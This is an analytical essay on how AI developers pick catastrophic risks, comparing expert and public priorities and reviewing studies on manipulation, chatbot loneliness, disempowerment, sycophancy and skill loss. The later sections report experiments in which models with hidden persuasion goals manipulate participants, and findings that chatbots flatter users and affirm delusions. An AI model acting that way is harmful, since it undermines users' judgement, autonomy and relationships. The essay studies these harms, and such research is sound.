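
OpenAI uses what it calls a holistic risk assessment to choose which capabilities to track, starting with its own research. "Where appropriate", it adds feedback from academics, independent experts, industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, and the US government and its partners. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders approves the account of how each tracked capability could cause severe harm, and it recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject those recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

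In its later Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI adds the European Commission to the list. It also says that it "may" seek input from experts "and other stakeholders", which allows it to ask users but doesn't oblige it to. Users' one definite role is to report problems, since OpenAI counts support tickets among the ways it might learn of a safety incident. They have no comparable way to ask the company to list a new danger. Everyone the document names as able to propose changes to it works for OpenAI.

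Every three to six months, specialists at Anthropic draft a Risk Report, which must state how the company chose the catastrophic risks it assesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development goes ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and appoint some of its directors. The board and the trust must also approve the decision if the case for going ahead relies heavily on competitors' models already posing similar risks.

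Anthropic requires outside reviewers to have experience with tests for dangerous capabilities, and to have no financial interest in the company or close personal ties to anyone there. A review is compulsory if the trust requests one, or if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that matters to the level of risk.

These rules do more to protect reviewers' independence than to widen the list of risks. Anthropic asks reviewers whether a report has enough information to assess "the identified risks" and how to reduce those risks further. Reviewers may say that the company has identified the wrong risks, but Anthropic doesn't ask them to. Reviewers with the required background are also more likely to notice that a report omits a route to a biological weapon than that it omits loneliness.

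Google and Meta have relied on a similar mix of specialists and managers. Under Google's framework of February 2025, internal councils approved its plans for dangerous models. Under Meta's framework from the same month, internal and external experts helped identify the threats, and a leadership team decided about release.

Of these arrangements, Anthropic's trust comes closest to representing the public, because its purpose is to hold the company to its mission of benefiting humanity, but the public doesn't elect the trustees.

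### What 272 experts ranked highest

Developers don't publish rankings of all the risks they considered, so the best available comparison comes from outside research. Saeri and colleagues ran a *Delphi study*, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The method makes it harder for senior people to sway the rest, and it clears up disagreements that come only from misreading a definition. The study began with 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

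The experts considered two scenarios for the five years to 2030. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept these descriptions short, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual:

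| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities (such as deception or weapons design) | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (developers or states racing each other) | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

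Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With pragmatic mitigations, five stayed above 10%. Three of them are in the table, and the other two are environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the twelve frameworks that METR compared has an entry for either of those two.

If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the estimates this way, because the catastrophes are probably correlated and nobody asked the experts for a combined figure. Still, a result this high raises the question of what the experts meant by a catastrophe.

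The definition of catastrophe was broad enough to include either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and the experts don't all seem to have counted those losses in the same way. One expert, writing about fraud, put the catastrophic level at $20 billion a year, apparently by dividing $100 billion by the five years of the forecast, and concluded that AI-assisted scams had already passed it. On that reading, losses from ordinary crime can add up to a catastrophe over time. Another expert could have read the same definition and pictured a single financial collapse, and the published average would combine the two answers.

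Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower figures, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but they used much stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. They describe their percentages as summaries of what the experts believe, not as measured frequencies.

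The choice of experts matters too. To qualify, a person needed two years' work on AI risk or three substantial contributions to research or policy on it. A psychologist who had studied loneliness for 30 years wouldn't have qualified without also working on AI. The team invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them completed the survey. The other respondents came through a public form and professional networks. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than most of their colleagues. About 79% of the sample came from Europe or North America, and 68% were men.

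Only nine of the experts worked for frontier AI companies, so the study shows very little about how developers' own staff would rank the same risks. It is better evidence of what developers might hear if they consulted the wider field.

### Why overreliance came 8th and 20th

The experts also chose up to three risks that most concerned them over the same five years. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), centralisation of power (23.5%) and large-scale disinformation (22.1%). Overreliance, which covers the widow's dependence on her chatbot, ranked 8th among these concerns but 20th by severity.

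All the experts could choose overreliance as a concern, but only those who claimed expertise in it, at most 111 people, rated its severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have chosen some risks outside their own field because those risks were more prominent to them. If so, the people who know most about overreliance may be less alarmed by it than the other experts, which would be a good reason to trust the lower rank.

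The severity scale probably also lowered overreliance's ranking, since it has no column for autonomy or relationships. Experts had to translate the harm into something the scale did include. One expert cited lawyers who had filed documents containing material that an AI system had made up, and estimated that a single case could easily cost $10,000. That is a real cost of trusting AI too much, but it is unrelated to the harm of gradually losing touch with friends.

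The five-year limit could also make experts' top concerns differ from the risks they expect to be most severe. One expert chose the loss of human agency as a top concern partly because the best chance of avoiding the worst outcomes might come within five years. Similarly, an expert could expect moderate harm from overreliance by 2030 and still think it one of the most urgent risks to work on, because the worst harm could come later.

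The gap between 8th and 20th may also look larger than it is. The top five risks differed in average severity by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and scores for the others tended to cluster around the middle level. A small drop in score could therefore move a risk down many places.

The study can't show how much each of these causes contributed. The scale and the time limit seem more likely explanations than publicity, because experts described both problems in their written comments. However, Saeri and colleagues published only some of those comments. A developer that used only the severity ranking would put overreliance near the bottom, even though many of the same experts would have said the risk needed attention.

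### Who is exposed and who is responsible

The experts rated how vulnerable seven groups were to each of 24 risks and how much responsibility each group had for addressing it. They judged users, and people affected by AI without using it directly, to be highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks, but gave them moderate responsibility at most. They assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They rated these developers as only moderately to highly vulnerable, mainly to lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputations.

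Saeri and colleagues note that it is normal in other industries for the people at risk to be different from the people responsible for preventing the harm. Passengers die in plane crashes, but engineers and regulators are responsible for preventing them. Aviation enforces that responsibility through compulsory standards and legal liability, which are new or missing for many AI risks. Without them, a developer can gain from a risk that mostly falls on other people, which economists call *moral hazard*.

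Responsibility for preventing harm is also different from the right to decide how much the harm matters. A surgeon is responsible for operating safely, but the patient decides whether relief from back pain is worth a 1% chance of paralysis. Most of the experts' reasons for giving developers responsibility concern developers' control over how models work. That control lets a company reduce a risk, but it doesn't make the company a good judge of whether its users would rather lose money, privacy or friends.

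### What the public worries about

Surveys that ask about particular harms suggest that the public would write a different list from developers. In late 2025, Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI. The most common fears were job loss (64%), cognitive dependency, or losing the ability to think for oneself (56%), and misinformation (52%). No developer's framework, including Anthropic's, has a threshold for cognitive dependency. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI* reports that only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make the right decisions about building and deploying the technology.

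People also raise such harms without a list in front of them. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* reports a survey from June 2025 in which 57% of US adults rated AI's risks to society as high. When Pew, a polling organisation, asked this group for their main reason, answers fell most often under these themes:

| Main reason for rating the risks as high | Share of that group |
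|---|---|
| Erosion of human abilities and connections | 27% |
| Damage to accurate information | 18% |
| Difficulty of controlling AI | 17% |
| Crime and other malicious uses | 11% |

Kennedy, Yam and colleagues reported for Pew that 53% of respondents in the same survey expected AI to worsen people's ability to think creatively, while 16% expected it to help.

Far fewer people think that AI has already harmed them in this way. In February 2026, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 7% of US adults thought chatbots hurt their own relationships and 6% thought they helped. For creativity, 11% reported harm and 21% reported a benefit. Only about half of the adults used chatbots, so roughly one user in seven saw harm to relationships and one in five saw harm to creativity.

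The difference could mean that people exaggerate the danger to others, that the harm takes time, or that it is hard to notice in oneself. The widow enjoys her evenings with the chatbot and might sincerely answer that it has done her no harm, because she blames her friends for drifting away. Surveys like these are good evidence of what people fear, but they don't reliably measure how much harm has occurred.

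AI experts share some of the public's worries but not others. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, compared 5,410 US adults with 1,013 authors and presenters from AI conferences, using surveys from 2024. These are the shares who were extremely or very concerned:

| Possible harm | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
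| Less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Job loss | 56% | 25% |
| Biased decisions | 55% | 55% |

AI experts and the public were close on information and bias, where people who build AI see the errors for themselves. They differed most on jobs. Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 64% in 2024. Experts and the public also differed by 20 percentage points on human connection. A company that consulted only AI experts would hear less about this harm, even though technical knowledge of AI doesn't give them special knowledge of friendship.

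The public worries about more than everyday harms. GZERO Media (2026) describes an international poll in which loss of human control over AI was among the most common fears, alongside job losses and misuse. Travis M.'s *What's scaring people about AI?* compared 16 concerns and found that misinformation, scams and authoritarian control worried participants most. The order depends heavily on which options a survey offers. Most of these percentages also measure how many people have a worry, not how bad they think the outcome would be, so someone could report worrying about job loss and still think that an engineered pandemic would be far worse.

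### Dread, unfamiliarity and radon

Psychologists have studied disagreements about risk between experts and the public since the 1970s, often with nuclear power in mind. Paul Slovic summarised their findings in *Perception of Risk* (1987). In one exercise, members of the League of Women Voters, a US civic group, and a small group of professional risk assessors separately ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. The League's members ranked nuclear power first and X-rays 22nd, while the professionals ranked nuclear power 20th and X-rays 7th.

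The professionals' order closely followed the number of people each activity killed in a year. Other people's judgements also reflected two other factors. Slovic called the first dread, which is strongest when a hazard feels uncontrollable, could kill many people at once, or gives some people the benefits and others the danger. The second is unfamiliarity, which is greatest when a hazard is new, hard to observe or slow to show its effects. Slovic didn't dismiss these reactions as ignorance. It is reasonable to care whether a danger is distributed fairly, which a count of annual deaths doesn't measure.

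The US Environmental Protection Agency made a similar comparison in *Unfinished Business* (1987). About 75 of its managers and specialists compared 31 environmental problems by the cancer, other illness, ecological damage and loss of welfare they caused, and produced a separate ranking for each. They ranked indoor radon, a natural radioactive gas that seeps into houses and causes lung cancer, among the greatest health risks, and hazardous waste sites much lower. The public ranked the problems in roughly the reverse order, and the agency's own priorities were closer to public opinion than to its experts' estimates.

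Radon causes cancer invisibly over decades, and specialists who estimated the number of cases recognised a danger that most householders had overlooked. Experts therefore don't automatically rank sudden catastrophes above gradual harms. But the agency's specialists had set aside whether people took on a risk voluntarily and whether they shared it fairly, two of the things Slovic found the public cares about.

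With AI, experts and the public have partly swapped positions. OpenAI's criteria for a Tracked Category favour harms that are new, very large and impossible to undo, which are much the same qualities that made ordinary people fear nuclear power. The public often names job loss and misinformation, which are already familiar. This is probably because risk assessors in the 1970s could estimate annual deaths from most items on their list, whereas nobody has annual figures for pandemics designed with AI. Without such figures, experts have to rely more on imagining the worst case, as everyone else does.

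This means the developers can't defend their order with estimates of expected harm, whereas the agency's specialists could cite the expected number of cancers to defend putting radon above waste sites. The developers' order may still be right, because a hazard can be new, dreadful and extremely dangerous.

### Attempts to ask the public

OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to involve the public in decisions about AI, working with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. In *Alignment Assemblies*, the Project argues that a small share of the people likely to be affected currently decide matters such as "what constitutes appropriate risk".

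The project closest to that question is the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023). In it, 1,000 Americans, chosen to match the population, voted on statements about what mattered most in making AI safe and could add their own. According to the Citizens Foundation, a group that promotes public participation in government, participants contributed 44 of the 136 statements in the final pool, including all of the top five. Six participants later discussed the results with OpenAI, which had agreed to be what the Collective Intelligence Project calls a "committed audience".

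Participants wanted regulation and cared more about good governance than about any single danger. They also wanted to avoid relying too much on technology that people don't understand. The Collective Intelligence Project recommended tests for overreliance in its October 2023 report. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published two months later, didn't include overreliance among its tracked risks, and the 2025 version doesn't include it in its Tracked or Research Categories either.

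There are fair excuses for this. The exercise covered AI risks in general and didn't ask participants which dangers should stop a release. A preference for good governance is also hard to turn into an entry on a list of harms. But OpenAI received a specific request about overreliance from the project before publishing its first list, and left that harm to its other safety work.

Later projects mostly concerned how a chatbot should behave. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result. Anthropic later added one of these principles, about respect for people with disabilities, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. OpenAI's *Collective Alignment* describes a grant programme in which ten teams, chosen from nearly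 1,000 applicants, tested democratic ways to decide the rules for AI systems. OpenAI also asked more than 1,000 people worldwide how its models should behave. Longterm Wiki's *Collective Alignment* reports that the survey found broad agreement with OpenAI's Model Spec and that the answers informed changes to it.

Public input has therefore changed some of the instructions that models follow, but none of these projects asked people to choose the catastrophic risks in a safety framework. Anthropic's large survey did ask about harms. Its first results were published on 12 June 2026, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 8 July without a threshold for cognitive dependency. Less than a month is little time to act on a survey, and Anthropic hadn't promised to use the survey for this purpose.

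*A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* (2001), by Florig, Morgan and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a better way to rank risks. Experts first write a short summary of each risk, covering features such as expected deaths, uncertainty and how long the harm takes to appear. Participants then rank the risks alone, discuss them in small groups and rank them again. In a test, 218 risk managers ranked dangers to pupils at an invented school, and different groups produced similar rankings even when they disagreed about which features mattered most.

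The method would be harder to use for AI. Those participants already worked with risk, and good data exists on many of the things that injure schoolchildren. A summary of the risk from an AI-designed virus would have to give a range so wide that participants might ignore it. But the same uncertainty affects the company staff who rank these risks now.

### The case for expert control

There are good reasons not to let a public vote decide which dangers matter. Very few people can judge whether a model's advice would help someone grow a dangerous virus, and explaining the details to a panel could spread them. Some of the relevant knowledge about nuclear weapons is classified. Public concern also tends to follow the news, so a company guided by it might move staff from pandemics to the latest scandal. Experts can also find a serious harm that the public has missed, as in the radon case.

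These arguments are much stronger on how likely a harm is and how many people it would affect than on how bad one harm is compared with another. In the invented case of the pathogen and the persuasion campaign, the order depended on how many deaths were considered as bad as the loss of free elections. A virologist could improve the estimate for the pathogen, but has no more authority than anyone else on the value of an election.

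The choice of experts can also determine the ranking in advance. A company that consults virologists and security researchers will learn a great deal about viruses and hacking, but it is less likely to hear about overreliance unless it also asks psychologists, teachers or people who depend on chatbots. The company also has a commercial reason not to look very hard for overreliance, because heavy use of a chatbot can bring in revenue, which is not true of harms such as terrorist attacks. This can affect which harms receive attention even if everyone at the company acts in good faith.

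A defender of expert control could reply that the public's values are unstable. People asked to compare deaths with lost elections may never have considered the question, and a different wording could change their answer. This is a real difficulty, but leaving the ranking to the company doesn't avoid it. Staff who rank a pathogen above political persuasion have also judged what elections are worth, even if they never wrote down a figure.

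A company could separate the two kinds of judgement. Experts could estimate the chance and size of each harm, and a panel of ordinary people could say how much weight each kind of harm deserves. The panel wouldn't need dangerous technical details, and it could meet once a year instead of before every release. It might well put the pathogen first, as many experts would. If it ranked dependence on chatbots higher than the company did, the company could keep its own order but would have to explain whether it disagreed with the panel's values or the experts' estimates.

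## Measuring gradual harm to autonomy, relationships and knowledge

Experts can tell a public panel how large a harm is only if somebody has measured it. OpenAI requires its Tracked Categories to be measurable, and a developer can fairly say that it can test a model for help with a virus but has no such test for a lost friendship. Researchers can, however, test for manipulation before a release, and they have run several randomised trials on loneliness, most of which found small average effects or none. They know least about harm that takes years or affects a whole community.

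### What a test before release can show

When experts grade a model's advice about growing a virus, the grade doesn't depend much on who uses the model later. It measures what the model can do, which is most of what the developer needs to know.

The model is only part of the cause of gradual harm. The widow's chatbot might pass any test based on a single evening. To learn whether it caused her to lose her friends, a researcher would have to follow her for months and know what she would have done without it, since she may have been losing interest in the card game anyway. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the chatbot, so researchers randomly assign some people to use one and others to do something else. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so a later difference between them probably comes from the chatbot.

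A year-long trial might finish after the developer had replaced the model, too late to inform the decision to release it. The results could still help developers rank harms. If a trial found that people became lonelier because a model told them it missed them, the same behavior would probably have the same effect in the next model, and a developer could test for it in an afternoon.

### Nine experiments on manipulation

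Manipulation is easier to test than loneliness because its first effects can appear within one conversation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments on Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health. Google had already published some of the results in its safety report on the model.

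Participants began by giving an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. For example, they might say whether the police should use live facial recognition, how they would divide $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two invented supplements they preferred. The researchers then split them at random into three groups of about equal size:

- The control group read cards with arguments that favoured one side.
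- Another group talked to a model that had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side, with instructions not to deceive them or invent facts.
- The remaining group talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.

Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and could act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment. The table shows how many of those who began on the opposite side changed sides. The figures in brackets are odds ratios, which compare the odds of changing sides with those in the control group, so 1 means no difference.

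| Topic | Read cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% (1.83) | 49% (2.10) |
| Finance | 35% | 62% (3.05) | 65% (3.44) |
| Health | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42) |

The effects on behaviour were smaller. In finance, 62% of the people who talked to the manipulative model staked bonus money on their chosen strategy, compared with 52% of those who read cards. On public policy, the share willing to sign a petition rose from 34% to about 40%, but the rise in donations, from 12% to 15%, could have been due to chance. In health, neither measure of behaviour clearly changed.

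The health model with only a hidden goal was also less likely than the cards to strengthen views people already held (odds ratio 0.73). Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safeguards on health may have made it less engaging. The health cards, which looked like reviews from a focus group, may also have been unusually convincing. A manipulation score therefore depends on what the model is compared with, as well as on the model itself. It also depends on the country, because participants in India differed from those in the UK and US on most measures.

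Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. *Process harm* comes from trying to get round someone's reasoning, whether or not the attempt works. *Outcome harm* occurs if the attempt succeeds and the person's new belief or action is against their own interests. The researchers estimated process harm by having an AI judge count how many of the model's responses on public policy contained any of eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. The rate was 30.3% for the model told to manipulate and 8.8% for the one given only a hidden goal.

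The model told to manipulate used manipulative tactics more than three times as often, but it didn't change significantly more minds on public policy. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change of opinion, while blaming an out-group and casting doubt on other sources of information correlated with more. These correlations were exploratory, so they don't show that any one tactic caused the difference. But a developer that counted only manipulative phrases could easily misjudge which of two models was better at changing minds.

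Tests on simulated people give a different answer. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models hold 13,000 short conversations with another AI model that played the user. Models that manipulated more wore down the simulated user's resistance more, with a correlation of -0.89 between manipulation and resistance. That correlation is extremely strong, but each of the 65 data points behind it averages many conversations, which hides much of the variation. Simulated people also seem to draw out more manipulation than real ones. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated ones, the share of manipulative responses from the model told to manipulate rose from 30.3% to 64.5%. Simulations are cheap enough to run on every model, but only experiments with people can show whether the results apply to real users.

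In the DeepMind experiments, the AI judge was about 95% accurate on clear examples but matched ordinary reviewers on only 57% of difficult ones. The opinion measures also count people whom the model persuaded with good arguments, which is not a harm. For gradual harm, the main limitation is that participants had only one conversation and gave their new opinion immediately afterwards. Akbulut and colleagues did consider slow damage, however. They measured small effects partly because low-level harm to individuals could add up to large-scale harm to society.

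### Loneliness after a day, a month and a year

A chatbot can make people feel less lonely for a short time. In one experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), the average loneliness score of 54 people who talked to a chatbot fell from 33.5 to 26.8, about the same improvement as for 46 people who talked to a person. Watching a YouTube video had no significant effect. A fair ranking of harms should take this benefit into account.

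The benefit seems to fade in longer trials. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 first-semester students. Each student texted another student, talked to a supportive chatbot or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot helped no more than the journal. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial with 183 people, in which a companion chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships compared with word games. The word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot.

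OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a larger trial on dependence, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of conversation (personal, impersonal or open-ended).

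The differences between the groups were small and mixed. After adjusting for time spent using the chatbot, people who used either voice mode were slightly less lonely and less dependent on it than those who used text, though this advantage faded with heavy use. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but less dependent. On average, participants ended the month a little less lonely and socialised a little less. Every group used a chatbot, so these changes could have come from the season or a holiday instead.

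In the trial, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This is the trial's most worrying result, but also one of its weakest, because participants chose how long to talk, and loneliness might have led some of them to talk more. The average participant also spent only 5.3 minutes a day with ChatGPT, far less than someone who talks to a chatbot most evenings.

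Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, dealt with part of this problem by controlling the chatbot's personality. They adjusted one model's internal workings to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. They assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to one version every weekday for four weeks, and gave another 1,506 people a single conversation for comparison.

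The warmer versions scored 11 points higher than the cold ones for engagement after the first conversation, on a scale of 100, but only 4 points higher after the twentieth. Their effect on attachment lasted longer than their effect on engagement. Over the month, their users reported an average of about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and this sadness grew faster than it did among users of the cold versions. Yet people felt less understood as the weeks passed, and a month of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health. Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, and a model's memory of earlier conversations didn't affect how much people liked it.

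Kirk and colleagues showed that the personality a developer gives a chatbot can cause users to become attached to it. They didn't show that the attachment harmed anyone, since a lack of benefit isn't a harm. A person who feels sad when a month-long study ends may have forgotten the chatbot a week later.

A longer study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), suggests how attachment could do damage. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users. Users who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being.

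This is close to what happened to the widow, but the effects were tiny. People whose early use was one standard deviation (a typical difference between people) above average were predicted to have well-being about 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later. The link was indirect, through continued use, and early use had no significant direct link to later well-being. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants didn't complete the second survey, and they may have differed from those who did. Zhang and colleagues measured later chatbot use and time with people in the same survey, so people might have turned to chatbots after losing friends.

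Trials of this size can't detect rare harms, however serious. Suppose 10 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year and dependence on chatbots raises that to 11, the invented increase used earlier to test OpenAI's criteria. A trial would need roughly 16 million people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Fang and colleagues studied 981 people for a month. Their results are good evidence that light use has no large average effect on loneliness, but they provide almost no evidence about whether dependence kills thousands of people a year. Only the largest developers have enough users for such a comparison, and they would also need access to death records.

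### Autonomy in 1.5 million conversations

Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere studied autonomy by analysing about 1.5 million conversations people had with the chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. Their paper, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), defines an interaction as disempowering if it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less consistent with their values.

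A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They used one AI model to remove clearly irrelevant conversations, such as routine technical work, and a stronger one to grade the remaining 110,233 from "none" to "severe". A conversation has severe potential to distort a user's view of reality if, for example, the chatbot confirms their delusion that the government is plotting against them. It has severe potential to distort a user's actions if they hand over many decisions in different parts of life.

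About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, but each still occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

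Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had already happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In another 0.018%, users seemed to have acted against their own values. Some regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found no confirmed cases for value judgements. They think the true rates are probably higher, because few people return to a chatbot to say they regret what they did.

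Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favourably than conversations in general. Customer satisfaction is therefore a poor way to detect the harm, and a developer that relied on immediate ratings might count its most harmful conversations among its best. Kirk and colleagues found a related problem, that people's first impressions of a warm chatbot exaggerated how engaging they would find it a month later.

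The study would probably miss a young man who asks a chatbot before he forms a view, because it graded each conversation separately and none of his would rate above mild. Anthropic's privacy rules limited the researchers to single transcripts, but a developer could follow consenting users over time and ask them every few months to make some decisions without help.

Researchers would still have to decide when relying on advice becomes a harm. A patient who follows a doctor's instructions isn't disempowered in any worrying sense. Sharma and colleagues also don't count a lost skill as disempowerment unless people need it to understand the world or act on their values. Their example of a loss that doesn't count is someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS.

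### Flattery, lost skill and shared knowledge

When Claude risked distorting someone's view of reality, it usually did so by agreeing with them, rarely by inventing facts. Researchers call this habit of telling users what they want to hear *sycophancy*. Unlike a slow loss of judgement, sycophancy can have effects visible within a single experiment.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied how sycophancy affects personal conflicts in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). In two experiments with 1,604 people, participants who received flattering responses became more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. The experiments measured intentions, so they don't show how many friendships ended. But they do support the idea that a model's flattery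 can damage people's relationships, and developers can test for flattery before release.

Skill loss is easier to measure when the work has a clear result. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel during an examination. The researchers looked only at examinations that doctors did without this help. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the AI arrived and 22.4% afterwards.

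If the whole difference came from lost skill, doctors would have missed adenomas in 6 more patients out of every 100. But the study had no comparison group of clinics without AI, and the later patients may have had fewer adenomas or busier doctors. The result also concerns only examinations without AI. A clinic that used the system for every patient could still find more adenomas, as long as the system never failed.

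*Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) gives stronger evidence that assistance can interfere with learning, and that the effect depends on the tool's design. In this randomised experiment, nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students received different kinds of help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than those without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. A version designed to give hints instead of answers improved practice results even more and largely avoided the drop in exam scores. A developer that measured only how well students did while using its product would have missed the harm to learning.

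Some damage to shared knowledge shows up only when researchers compare many people's work. Sharma and colleagues cite two studies in which people who worked with AI produced more similar writing or ideas. Each person's essay might be as good as before, or better, while the group as a whole considered fewer possibilities.

An accuracy test would also miss what happened to the town that lost its newspaper. A better study would compare similar towns where residents switched to AI summaries at different times, then measure how many reporters remained and how quickly someone noticed bad contracts. It would take years and have to separate the effect of AI from the long decline of local newspapers. None of the experiments described here measured whether a community had become worse at finding out what was true.

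### From a rate to a yearly count

To compare a gradual harm with a pandemic, a developer needs to know how many people it affects. Sharma and colleagues estimated that in a service with 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of those conversations would have severe potential to distort the user's perception of reality. ChatGPT is now larger than that, with 1.2 billion weekly users according to OpenAI's Adam Fry, as reported in ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026).

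If each of those users had only one conversation a week, there would be about 62 billion conversations a year (1.2 billion × 52). At Claude's rate of 0.076%, about 47 million of them would have severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. If each affected user had 20 such conversations a year, that would be about 2.4 million people.

Claude's rate may not apply to ChatGPT. About 40% of Claude's conversations were about software, where the risk was low, so a service that people use more for personal advice could have a higher rate. The models have also changed since December 2025, and newer ones might be less likely to confirm delusions.

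The count depends even more on the AI classifier's mistakes. Sharma and colleagues' rate implies that the classifier rated about 1,140 of the 110,233 screened conversations as severe. If it wrongly gave that rating to 1% of the conversations that weren't severe, about 1,100 of the 1,140 were false alarms and only about 40 were real cases. The table shows how the yearly count changes with this false-positive rate, assuming that the classifier found every real case. The last column is based on an invented rate of 1 death or grave injury per 10,000 real cases.

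| False-positive rate among screened conversations | Real severe cases in the sample | Conversations a year at ChatGPT's size | Deaths or grave injuries a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,140 | 47 million | 4,700 |
| 0.1% | 1,030 | 43 million | 4,300 |
| 0.5% | 590 | 25 million | 2,500 |
| 1% | 40 | 1.6 million | 160 |

With the invented injury rate, the harm would reach OpenAI's severity floor of thousands of deaths or grave injuries if the classifier wrongly flagged 1 in 200 harmless conversations, but would fall far below it in a single year if the classifier wrongly flagged 1 in 100. A classifier that is 99% accurate on harmless conversations is therefore not accurate enough to rank a harm this rare.

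Sharma and colleagues didn't formally measure the classifier's false-positive rate. They compared its ratings with human ratings of 50 conversations, and it chose the same level 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Fifty conversations are far too few to establish that false positives are rare. Even if the classifier had raised no false alarms in 50 harmless conversations, its true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 6%. Showing that the rate was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless conversations without a false alarm.

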